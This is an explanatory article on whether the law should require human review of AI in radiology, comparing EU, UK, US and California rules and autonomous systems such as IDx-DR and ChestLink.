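# Should the law require a human in the loop in radiology and other professional work?

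## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement, and where does AI enter a radiologist's work?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must review a case and act on it before an automated system's output takes effect. The usual test case is radiology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from X-rays and other scans. AI systems in radiology sort examinations by urgency, mark possible tumours, estimate how suspicious they look and draft the report. In most places a doctor still signs that report and is responsible for it, though a few products in Europe already report normal X-rays without a doctor reading them. People who debate whether the law should require a doctor's review often mean different things by "human in the loop", and the differences are easiest to see in a single examination.

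### One chest X-ray, from referral to report

A patient with a persistent cough sees a general practitioner, who asks the local hospital for a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the image and checks its quality. The image then joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting to be read. A radiologist opens it, compares it with any earlier images and with the practitioner's note, dictates the findings and a short conclusion (the "impression"), and signs the report. Sign-off makes the report final and makes a named clinician responsible for the result. The report goes back to the general practitioner. If it describes a suspicious shadow, the patient has a CT scan, which uses X-rays to produce more detailed, cross-sectional images.

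AI can enter a radiologist's work before the radiologist has seen any images, by reordering the queue. Under the *Product Classification* of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, this triage software may prioritise an examination or notify a clinician, but it gives no other information from the image. A review article, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), cites a simulation in which reordering cut the average reporting delay for critical chest X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7. In another simulation, the average wait for findings such as a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, but the longest waits could grow without specific safeguards. An examination that the software wrongly ranks as normal drops to the back of the queue. The gain was smaller in a live deployment on CT scans that showed blood clots in the lung, where the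 delay fell from 59.9 minutes to 47.6.

Reading X-rays sooner does not always speed up diagnosis. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested using AI to reorder the X-ray worklist in a randomised trial called LungIMPACT, at five National Health Service trusts in England. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Radiologists reported the X-rays sooner, but patients then waited for CT scans and clinic appointments as before. The trial team advised against using AI to reorder the worklist in this setting, according to *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

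Once the radiologist opens the image, software can mark a suspicious region. The US regulation for this type of device, *§ 892.2070 Medical image analyzer* (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA), covers software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality, including nodules (small round spots) in the lung. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each detection is real.

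Scoring goes further than marking where a radiologist should look, because a score estimates what is there, for instance how likely a nodule is to be cancer. For software that characterises possible cancers, eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinical user. The manufacturer must test the software on its own and also show that readers perform better with it than without it.

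AI is also used to write radiology reports. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Imaging Technology News that reporting used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. He co-founded Rad AI, which sells reporting software, so the figure deserves some caution. Rad AI's best-known product turns the radiologist's dictated findings into an impression, so the radiologist has already looked at the image when the software starts to write. Vision–language models, which learn from images and text together, can draft the findings from the image itself, before the radiologist has looked at it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes early drafts of this kind as clinically acceptable under constrained conditions. A radiologist who receives one has to work out what is wrong with the text or missing from it, which is a different task from describing an image afresh.

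Finally, AI can take the radiologist's place. If the software finds nothing abnormal, it can close the examination and send a normal report to the general practitioner. However, *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, describes most FDA-authorised image-analysis aids as decision support rather than primary diagnostic tools.

### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

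With a *human in the loop*, a radiologist looks at each patient's X-ray and accepts, edits or rejects the software's mark, score or draft. Nothing goes to the general practitioner until the radiologist has signed.

With a *human on the loop*, the software sends out results on its own while a radiologist supervises the system as a whole. She might track how many X-rays the software labels normal each week, re-read a sample, and check whether a new X-ray machine has changed the results. She can stop the system, but she does not review each case.

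*Autonomous reporting* means that the AI issues a final result for an examination that no clinician has read. The term applies whether or not a radiologist is on the loop, supervising the AI.

A department can use all of these arrangements at once, even on the same X-ray. When software reorders the queue, the radiologist still reads and signs every examination, so there is a human in the loop for the report. But nobody approves the new order, which takes effect as soon as the software produces it. If a cancer sits at the bottom of the list for three weeks, the radiologist's correct reading comes too late to prevent the delay, and a law requiring her signature would not have prevented it either.

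The arrangement can also vary by patient. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes highly automated triage in which software may filter out clear-cut cases but must send every borderline or ambiguous examination to an expert. If the software closes the examinations it filters out, a doctor reviews patients with visible abnormalities but not those the software considers healthy, including any whose cancer it confidently missed.

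### Four things a rule may demand

A human-in-the-loop rule may require that a person looks at every image, that a person signs the report, that a person can overrule the system, or that a named person answers for the result. In a traditional reading room, one radiologist does all of this within a few minutes, so there was little reason to distinguish these requirements. With AI in the workflow, one can be met without any of the others, as some simplified examples using the same chest X-ray show.

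Suppose software reports every X-ray taken in a day, and a trainee looks at each one afterwards for practice. A person has seen every image, but he doesn't sign the reports, can't change them, and won't be held accountable if they are wrong.

Suppose a consultant releases forty software-written reports under her name with one click. She has opened none of the images, she cannot edit the reports on the release screen, and the hospital's contract makes the manufacturer responsible for errors. This would satisfy a rule that required only a clinician's signature, but it is not sign-off in the full sense, which includes taking responsibility.

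The power to overrule can also exist separately. A duty radiologist may be able to withdraw any result the software issues but look at an X-ray only when something prompts her to. She signs none of the reports, and the hospital is responsible for them. Her power can help a patient only if she has a reason to open that patient's X-ray.

Finally, a hospital may name its medical director as the person who answers for everything the software reports. This gives patients someone to hold to account. If the software misses a patient's cancer, the director must explain the error and bear the consequences, even though she never saw the X-ray or signed the report and the system gives her no way to change an individual result.

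Existing texts differ in which of these demands they make. The US regulation on cancer-scoring software assigns the *decision* to the clinical user. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, require *looking*. They pay for an examination only if a licensed physician performs the final read, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* stresses that the radiologist must have the authority to *override* the AI, for example by rejecting its prediction on a prostate scan in light of the patient's other clinical information.

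### What accuracy means when disease is rare

How much a human reading adds depends partly on how often the software misses disease and how often it flags healthy patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a reader or system flags. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it passes as normal. A patient whose X-ray has been flagged wants to know the *positive predictive value*, the probability that she has the disease, which depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people examined.

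The table uses a realistic rate of lung cancer from LungIMPACT, whose 93,326 X-rays included 558 cases, or about six per 1,000. It applies that rate to 1,000 screened people and assumes a sensitivity of 83% (five cancers out of six) and a specificity of 90%. These accuracy figures are not measurements of any product.

| | Software flags the X-ray | Software passes it as normal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
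| Lung cancer | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No lung cancer | 99 | 895 | 994 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

Of the 104 people with a flagged X-ray, five have cancer, a positive predictive value of just under 5%. The other 99 are false alarms that someone has to rule out. If the disease were ten times as common, the same software would flag 50 of 60 cancers and 94 of 940 people without cancer. The positive predictive value would rise to about 35%, only because there would be more cancers to find. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide to the software's performance, since a program that called all 1,000 X-rays normal would be right 99.4% of the time and miss all six cancers.

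Much of the dispute over autonomous reporting concerns the 896 X-rays that the software passes as normal. For 895 of them, skipping the radiologist's reading frees time that a short-staffed department could spend on sicker people. The remaining one belongs to a patient with a cancer that nobody will now look for. Requiring a radiologist to read all 896 gives that patient another chance, since human and software errors only partly overlap, as *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out. But the radiologist would have to stay alert through hundreds of normal images that the software has already called normal, which raises concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence.

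The table's rate may not hold for people without symptoms who accept an invitation to screening, because the trial's patients were referred by their general practitioners. Some of the 994 without lung cancer will have other abnormalities, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, which software that closes normal examinations has to recognise too.

### Why radiology is the usual test case

Radiology has far more authorised AI than any other part of medicine, at least in the United States. It accounted for 1,094 (76.5%) of the 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's public list of AI devices up to the end of 2025, according to Lee and Youn's *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Cardiovascular medicine came next with 136. Neurology had 65, and pathology, which also depends on reading images, had nine. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in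 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

These are authorisation records, so an updated version of an old product can count again. More than two fifths of the radiology records were for general image-processing or image-management software that Lee and Youn could not tie to one type of scan, and much of that software probably has little to do with diagnosis. Lee and Youn also caution that the list does not show how many hospitals use any of these products.

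Lee and Youn trace the concentration largely to an early start. Radiology adopted a common digital image format, DICOM, in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before most specialties had anything comparable. This gave developers large stores of machine-readable examples, and the task was well defined. Pouyan Golshani, an interventional radiologist who led a separate analysis of the same 1,430 records, adds in a press release from his software company, GigHz (2026), that radiology already had systems that carry each scan to the person who reads it, so developers could add their software to those systems. He does not think this means that radiology is easy or that the job is close to automation.

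Radiology also has the best-known failed forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a shortage. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton now says that he meant only image analysis and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The profession's growth is weak evidence on whether a human reader is necessary. Demand for scans has risen, and radiologists do much besides reading them. American hospitals also have a strong reason to employ physicians for the final read, however well the software performs, as long as public insurers pay only for a physician's.

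## What does the law require of AI-assisted diagnosis today?

Few laws explicitly require a radiologist to read every image. The requirement usually comes from several sets of rules written at different times and for different purposes. Device law limits the uses for which a manufacturer may sell software. Licensing law limits who may diagnose patients. Payment rules determine which readings an insurer will pay for, and data protection law limits which decisions an organisation may leave to a computer.

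A hospital that wants its software to report normal chest X-rays without a doctor reading them must satisfy every set of rules that applies. A regulator might approve the software for autonomous reporting, but that would not change who may practise medicine, and a new licensing law would not oblige an insurer to pay.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act demands

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out a detailed rule on human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which will include most AI in radiology. Software is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled devices need such an assessment, including diagnostic imaging software. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves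 could fall outside the high-risk category.

In July 2026 EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component. It no longer includes AI that serves only purposes such as service efficiency or automation, unless a failure would endanger health. This change probably doesn't exempt software that reorders the reading queue, because such software is usually a medical device in its own right, and a wrong ranking can delay a cancer diagnosis.

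Article 14 of the AI Act has five paragraphs. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives their current wording.

Paragraph 1 requires the manufacturer to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

Paragraph 2 sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital running software meant for adults on a child's X-ray.

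Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build a safeguard into the product, such as a report screen that stays locked until the radiologist has opened the image. It can also specify one for the hospital to carry out, such as re-reading a sample every week.

Under paragraph 4, the manufacturer must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

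- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities could be read as requiring a person for each case, because a radiologist cannot disregard the software's result for a patient she doesn't know about.

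Most of the wording, however, supports the opposite reading. Paragraph 1 requires a system that people *can* oversee, and paragraph 4 requires the manufacturer to *enable* them to act, but neither requires anyone to check each output. Paragraph 3 also mentions levels of autonomy, which would serve little purpose if every system needed the same case-by-case review.

The contrast with paragraph 5 is stronger evidence. That paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.) This double check is "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures.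 EU lawmakers evidently knew how to require a human check of every result, and they did not do so for diagnosis.

Article 14 therefore seems to allow a human on the loop, provided she can really detect problems and intervene. It does not yet apply to medical devices, so no court has tested this reading.

### What the hospital must do

The hospital is a *deployer* under the AI Act, and its duties are in Article 26. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A consultant who can release software-written reports but cannot edit them has no useful authority. The text does not require these people to be doctors, and Osborne Clarke's version of Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff.

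The hospital must also monitor the software. If the hospital has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

For an individual patient, the most important duty may be the Article 26(1) duty to use the system according to its instructions. Those instructions must describe the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the human oversight measures. If a manufacturer sells its software as an aid for a radiologist who reads every X-ray, the hospital must have a radiologist read every X-ray. That requirement comes from the product the manufacturer chose to sell, so another company could sell a similar program with instructions for autonomous reporting if that program passed assessment.

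A hospital that let an AI tool meant to assist radiologists report without one would be ignoring the tool's instructions. It could also take on the manufacturer's legal duties, which pass to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The term covers unplanned changes to a system that alter the purpose for which it was assessed. It is debatable whether removing the radiologist from the workflow changes the system itself.

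### When the EU rules start to apply

Hospitals and manufacturers do not have to follow Articles 14 and 26 for medical devices yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new date is in Article 113 of the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's preamble, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

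Many existing products will stay exempt after that date. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, a manufacturer needs to have lawfully sold only one unit before the deadline to go on selling others of the same type and model. A company that sold a chest X-ray program to one hospital in July 2028 could sell the same program to a hundred more in 2030 without complying with Article 14, and the hospitals would be exempt from Article 26 for that program. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may include software for public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

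The European Parliament tried to take medical devices out of this regime. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply to Section A products alongside the product law. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, and lawmakers have to write AI requirements into the product law itself. The trade publication Medical Device Network reported that Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move the EU's two medical device regulations to Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed in the agreement of 7 May, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The agreement moved only machinery to Section B.

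Article 2(13) gives device manufacturers a smaller concession. The European Commission may limit certain duties under the AI Act where device law gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It could relax the manufacturer's oversight duties under Article 14, but it could not use this power to excuse hospitals from their duty under Article 26 to assign competent people to oversee the system.

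In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of the device regulations known as COM(2025) 1023. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would still have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopted detailed device rules. Parliament's Committee on Public Health is responsible for the file (Council of the EU, 2026), and Parliament and the Council will decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025). If they adopt the proposal before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to a chest X-ray program.

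For now, the main EU law on AI diagnostic products is the Medical Device Regulation. Under it, a few products already report normal X-rays without a doctor. Neither that regulation nor the AI Act determines who may practise medicine in each country, and Article 26 of the AI Act expressly preserves hospitals' other obligations under national law.

### Data protection and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and the AI Act leaves it unaffected. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Solely automated decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit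 consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards.

A normal report that no clinician has read could fall under Article 22, because it may end the search for a patient's cancer. A hospital might argue that the software only makes a finding and the general practitioner decides what to do about it.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected a similar argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had merely produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise the woman might have had no way to find out how SCHUFA had calculated her score, because the lender could not have explained it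 and SCHUFA could have denied making any decision about her.

By analogy, a radiologist's signature might not be enough to avoid Article 22 if she almost always follows the software without checking. The analogy is imperfect because she can form her own opinion from the X-ray, whereas the lender could not inspect SCHUFA's calculation. But the ruling makes it risky for a hospital to rely on a signature alone.

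Article 22 comes closer than Article 14 to requiring a person in each case, but it is easier to set aside. A national parliament could authorise autonomous reporting in a screening programme, with safeguards, or a hospital could ask each patient for explicit consent.

### The United Kingdom: an evaluation of every exposure

In the UK, the closest thing to a human-in-the-loop requirement comes from radiation safety law. X-rays and CT scans expose patients to ionising radiation, which carries a small risk of causing cancer, and patients take that risk for nothing if nobody interprets the images. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, or IR(ME)R, the employer, typically an NHS trust, must take steps to ensure that there is a recorded clinical evaluation of the outcome of each exposure.

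IR(ME)R requires someone competent to interpret the image and record the result, but that person need not be a radiologist. They act as an *operator*, meaning someone with adequate training whom the employer has authorised for the task. Specially trained radiographers report many X-rays in the NHS, and an orthopaedic surgeon may evaluate her own patients' images.

The Care Quality Commission, which enforces IR(ME)R in England, treats clinical evaluation as an operator's task. Software probably cannot be the operator, because the duties of training and authorisation assume a person. A trust that sent out unread normal reports would therefore have to say who the operator was. It could name a clinician who had approved the software and audited a sample of its work, but that fits poorly with a duty that applies to each exposure.

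MRI and ultrasound do not use ionising radiation, so IR(ME)R does not apply to them. A trust that wanted software to report normal knee MRIs on its own would not face this obstacle, even though the clinical risks might be similar.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) handles device approval separately. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Even if the MHRA approved a program for autonomous reporting, a trust using it on X-rays would still have to comply with IR(ME)R.

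UK data protection law has also moved away from the EU's wording. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement in it. A clinician who approved reports without looking at them would probably not meet that standard. The Act keeps tighter restrictions for health data.

### The United States: four separate obstacles

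The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who may use it. Most radiology AI is authorised to help a clinician interpret the image. This mainly restricts the manufacturer, which cannot market a device authorised as an aid as an autonomous reader. Federal law generally leaves doctors free to use an authorised device in other ways on their own patients, so the FDA's limits affect hospitals less directly.

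Device law allows some autonomous diagnosis. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a clinician interpreting them.

Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The exemption excludes any software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, so a program that marks lung nodules is regulated as a device even if a radiologist checks every mark. A program that reads the text of finished reports and suggests follow-up appointments might qualify.

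Federal law is most explicit about mammography. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations require a qualified *interpreting physician* to interpret mammograms. The physician needs a medical licence and specific training. To stay qualified, she must normally have interpreted at least 960 mammography examinations in the previous two years. The written report must include her name. Even if the FDA authorised software to read normal mammograms on its own, American clinics could not use it that way unless these rules changed.

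**Licensing.** Each state decides who may practise medicine. New York's Education Law counts "diagnosing" any human disease or physical condition as practising medicine, and limits the practice to people with a licence or other legal authorisation. Unauthorised practice is a felony. These provisions predate diagnostic AI, and it is unclear how a court would apply them to software. A prosecutor would presumably have to argue that the hospital or the manufacturer was practising medicine through the software.

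In California, only a licensed *natural person* may practise medicine. The Medical Board of California concludes in its *Legislative Analysis* (2026) that AI may not diagnose or treat patients. Doctors may use AI as a tool if they meet the ordinary standard of care.

**Payment.** Medicare pays separately for taking an image and for interpreting it, and it pays the interpretation fee only if a physician does the final read. A hospital that used autonomous reporting would lose that fee, though the payment rule doesn't prohibit the practice. The general safety and quality rules for hospitals that take part in Medicare also require the practitioner who interprets an image to sign the report.

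Medicare can make an exception for a single test. Since 2021 it has had a billing code for autonomous analysis of retinal photographs, but that code doesn't cover chest X-rays.

These obstacles are independent. If the FDA authorised a program to report normal chest X-rays on its own, a New York hospital that used it could still be accused of unlicensed practice, and Medicare would still not pay for the interpretation. If New York changed its licensing law instead, no manufacturer could lawfully market a program for that purpose. Even with both changes, a physician would have to interpret mammograms.

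### California's AB 1979

California has added a law specifically for AI, Assembly Bill 1979. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 as section 22758.5 of the Business and Professions Code, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Its text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), imposes two main duties on health facilities, clinics and medical practices.

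They must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The definition covers AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to aid decisions on diagnosis, treatment or the *timing* of care, so it seems to include software that reorders a radiologist's queue.

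They also may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, a clinic could not have an unlicensed assistant interpret X-rays under AI guidance. Trainees on supervised courses are an exception.

Newsom also signed Senate Bill 503, which takes effect on the same day. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law requires developers and deployers of clinical decision support systems to make reasonable efforts to identify biased effects on patients and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Developers must also tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known risks, training data and testing.

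### How the drafts of AB 1979 became weaker

Earlier versions of AB 1979 would have restricted AI much more. The changes matter because they show which requirements the legislature considered and dropped.

| Version | Main rule for hospitals, clinics and practices |
|---|---|
| Early draft | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
| Next version | No AI to *replace* that judgment |
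| 23 April 2026 | No clinical decision based *solely* on the AI's output, and a professional *exercises* independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it |
| Following version | The same ban on decisions based solely on AI, but the professional only *retains the ability* to exercise judgment when reviewing and approving |
| 2 July 2026 and final law | *Reasonable steps* to ensure that the professional retains that ability in caring for the patient, and no AI that independently performs a licensed function |

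The early draft would have ruled out nearly all AI in radiology, including software that only marks a nodule for a radiologist. The ban on replacing professional judgment met significant opposition, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April draft, and legislators substituted the ban on decisions based solely on AI. The California Radiological Society opposed the April draft and was still asking for changes in July. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), Mark Farouk of the California Hospital Association urged legislators in May to vote against the bill, but the association was neutral on the final version, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

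The April draft came close to requiring a human in the loop. It assumed that a professional would review and approve each clinical decision based on the AI's output, and it required them to use their own judgment. The final law has no approval step. It restores some of the protection by banning AI from performing certain functions independently, but only those that other laws already reserve for licensed professionals. The April draft's ban covered clinical decisions in general, including the assessment of a patient's condition.

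Some summaries overstate the law. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call", presents AB 1979 as requiring a provider to exercise independent judgment. The statute requires only reasonable steps to ensure that the provider retains the ability to exercise it.

The difference matters for the consultant described earlier, who releases forty reports unread. If she could have opened and corrected each one, the hospital can argue that she retained her ability to exercise judgment, although she never used it. If the release screen prevented her from changing anything, the hospital has a much weaker case. A hospital that gives her full access but only a few seconds per X-ray falls between these two cases. The statute does not set a minimum reading time or a maximum workload, so a licensing board or court would have to decide whether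 the hospital's steps were reasonable.

### What AB 1979 leaves open

AB 1979 also doesn't list the functions that require a licence, so a hospital has to consult other laws to work out what the ban on independent performance covers. Closing a chest X-ray as normal probably requires a licence, given the Medical Board's view that AI may not diagnose. Moving an X-ray to the back of the queue is harder to classify. It affects when a patient receives care, but it isn't clear that any law reserves the ordering of a worklist for a licensed professional.

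The statute's use of "independently" is also unclear. A program that issues final reports with no human involvement would clearly act independently, but the statute does not settle whether a program is independent when a radiologist monitors its results, re-reads a sample and can withdraw any report. A hospital could argue that her supervision makes the program part of her own practice. The licensing board could reply that no licensed person diagnosed the patients whose images she never saw.

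It is also unclear whether AB 1979 covers software that drafts reports. The measure exempts automated documentation that involves no professional judgment, such as a message telling a patient that her health record has been updated. A radiologist's impression does involve judgment, so a hospital would be unwise to assume that software that writes one is exempt.

Enforcement depends largely on existing regulators. One of the state's two medical boards has jurisdiction over a doctor who violates the law, and the board can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The final section sets no fine of its own, although the April draft would have allowed civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The section also does not protect clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software. AB 2575 would have done so, but Newsom vetoed it.

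## Which AI systems already report images without a doctor?

Regulators have allowed software to issue results for only a few kinds of examination without a clinician reading the image. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended software as a substitute for human readers in tuberculosis screening. ChestLink, a European product that reports normal chest X-rays, followed in 2022, and a mammography system from the Berlin company Vara followed in September 2026. WHO does not license devices, so each country must still approve the tuberculosis software it uses.

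| System | What it reports alone | What it passes on | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether a patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease | Patients with a positive result, and photographs it cannot read | People with symptoms or a previous diagnosis |
| Tuberculosis software | Whether a chest X-ray suggests tuberculosis | People above a chosen score, for a laboratory test | Children under 15 |
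| ChestLink | Normal chest X-rays | Every X-ray that it cannot confidently call normal | Reports of abnormal findings |
| Vara | Clearly normal screening mammograms | Every other examination | Women with symptoms, and diagnostic work |

### IDx-DR: a test for clinics with no eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the harm, so doctors advise regular eye examinations. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it noted that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year.

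IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a general practice do the check itself. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software analyses the photographs. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If it finds mild retinopathy or none, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the software gives no result, and the practice has to retake them or refer the patient.

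The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA advised against testing people with blurred vision, persistent loss of vision or floaters, because they need a full eye examination whatever the software's result. It also excluded pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress very quickly.

The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues ran the pivotal trial in ten primary care clinics with 900 participants. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a few hours of training, and no doctor interpreted them. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of about 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of about 90%. Both figures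 exceeded targets the investigators had set in advance.

The software therefore gave a negative result to 25 people who had the disease, or about one in 23 of its negative results. That would be hard to accept if IDx-DR had replaced an eye specialist's examination, but it was meant for clinics where nobody could interpret the photographs, and for patients who often had no examination at all. Requiring an eye doctor to check every result would have removed most of the benefit. The disease also usually progresses slowly, so a patient whose retinopathy the software misses has a reasonable chance of a correct result if she returns the following year.

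The FDA has since authorised other autonomous programs for the same disease, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

### Tuberculosis: software that decides who needs a laboratory test

Many of the countries with the most tuberculosis have very few radiologists. WHO's 2021 screening guidelines therefore allow software to replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its review covered the software products CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR.

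The software gives each X-ray a score for how strongly it suggests tuberculosis, and the screening programme chooses a threshold. People who score above the threshold have a laboratory test, usually one that looks for the bacterium's DNA in sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). The software doesn't diagnose tuberculosis, and a false alarm usually leads to one more test. Someone who scores below the threshold and reports no symptoms may go home without a laboratory test, so anyone whose disease the software misses can go untreated and infect others.

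WHO advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally. Scars from an earlier infection can raise a healthy person's score, for example, so a threshold that works in one district may lead to too much testing in another where such scars are more common. A lower threshold finds more cases but requires more laboratory tests, so a programme with few test kits may have to set a higher one and miss more cases.

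The result also covers only tuberculosis. A radiologist would normally report a lung tumour visible on the X-ray, but a low tuberculosis score does not rule one out. WHO's recommendation is therefore weak support for letting software report ordinary hospital X-rays without a radiologist, because the referring doctor wants to know about any important abnormality.

Screening teams in several countries now take the software into villages and prisons with portable X-ray machines. Many more products were on sale by 2025, when WHO issued a policy statement on using the software in tuberculosis screening.

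### ChestLink: ruling out every abnormality

ChestLink is designed to answer that broader question. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray shows no abnormality, and a radiologist reads the rest. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained a European CE mark for it in 2022, which allows the company to sell it across the EU for its stated purpose.

Most public information about ChestLink's performance comes from its maker, Oxipit, or people writing for the company. Erik Ranschaert, a visiting professor at Ghent University, writes on Oxipit's website that autonomous AI can safely filter out 20% to 40% of chest X-rays in a general hospital. He gives ChestLink's sensitivity as over 99%, meaning it would pass fewer than one in 100 abnormal X-rays as normal.

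A sensitivity of 99% is less reassuring when more patients have something wrong. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 600 of them abnormal, and the software reports 300 as normal without a doctor. If its sensitivity is exactly 99%, six of those 300 patients, or one in 50, would have an abnormality that it missed. If only 60 of the 1,000 X-rays were abnormal and the software still reported 300 as normal, it would miss fewer than one on average. Some missed abnormalities would be trivial, such as an old healed rib fracture, but others could be early cancers.

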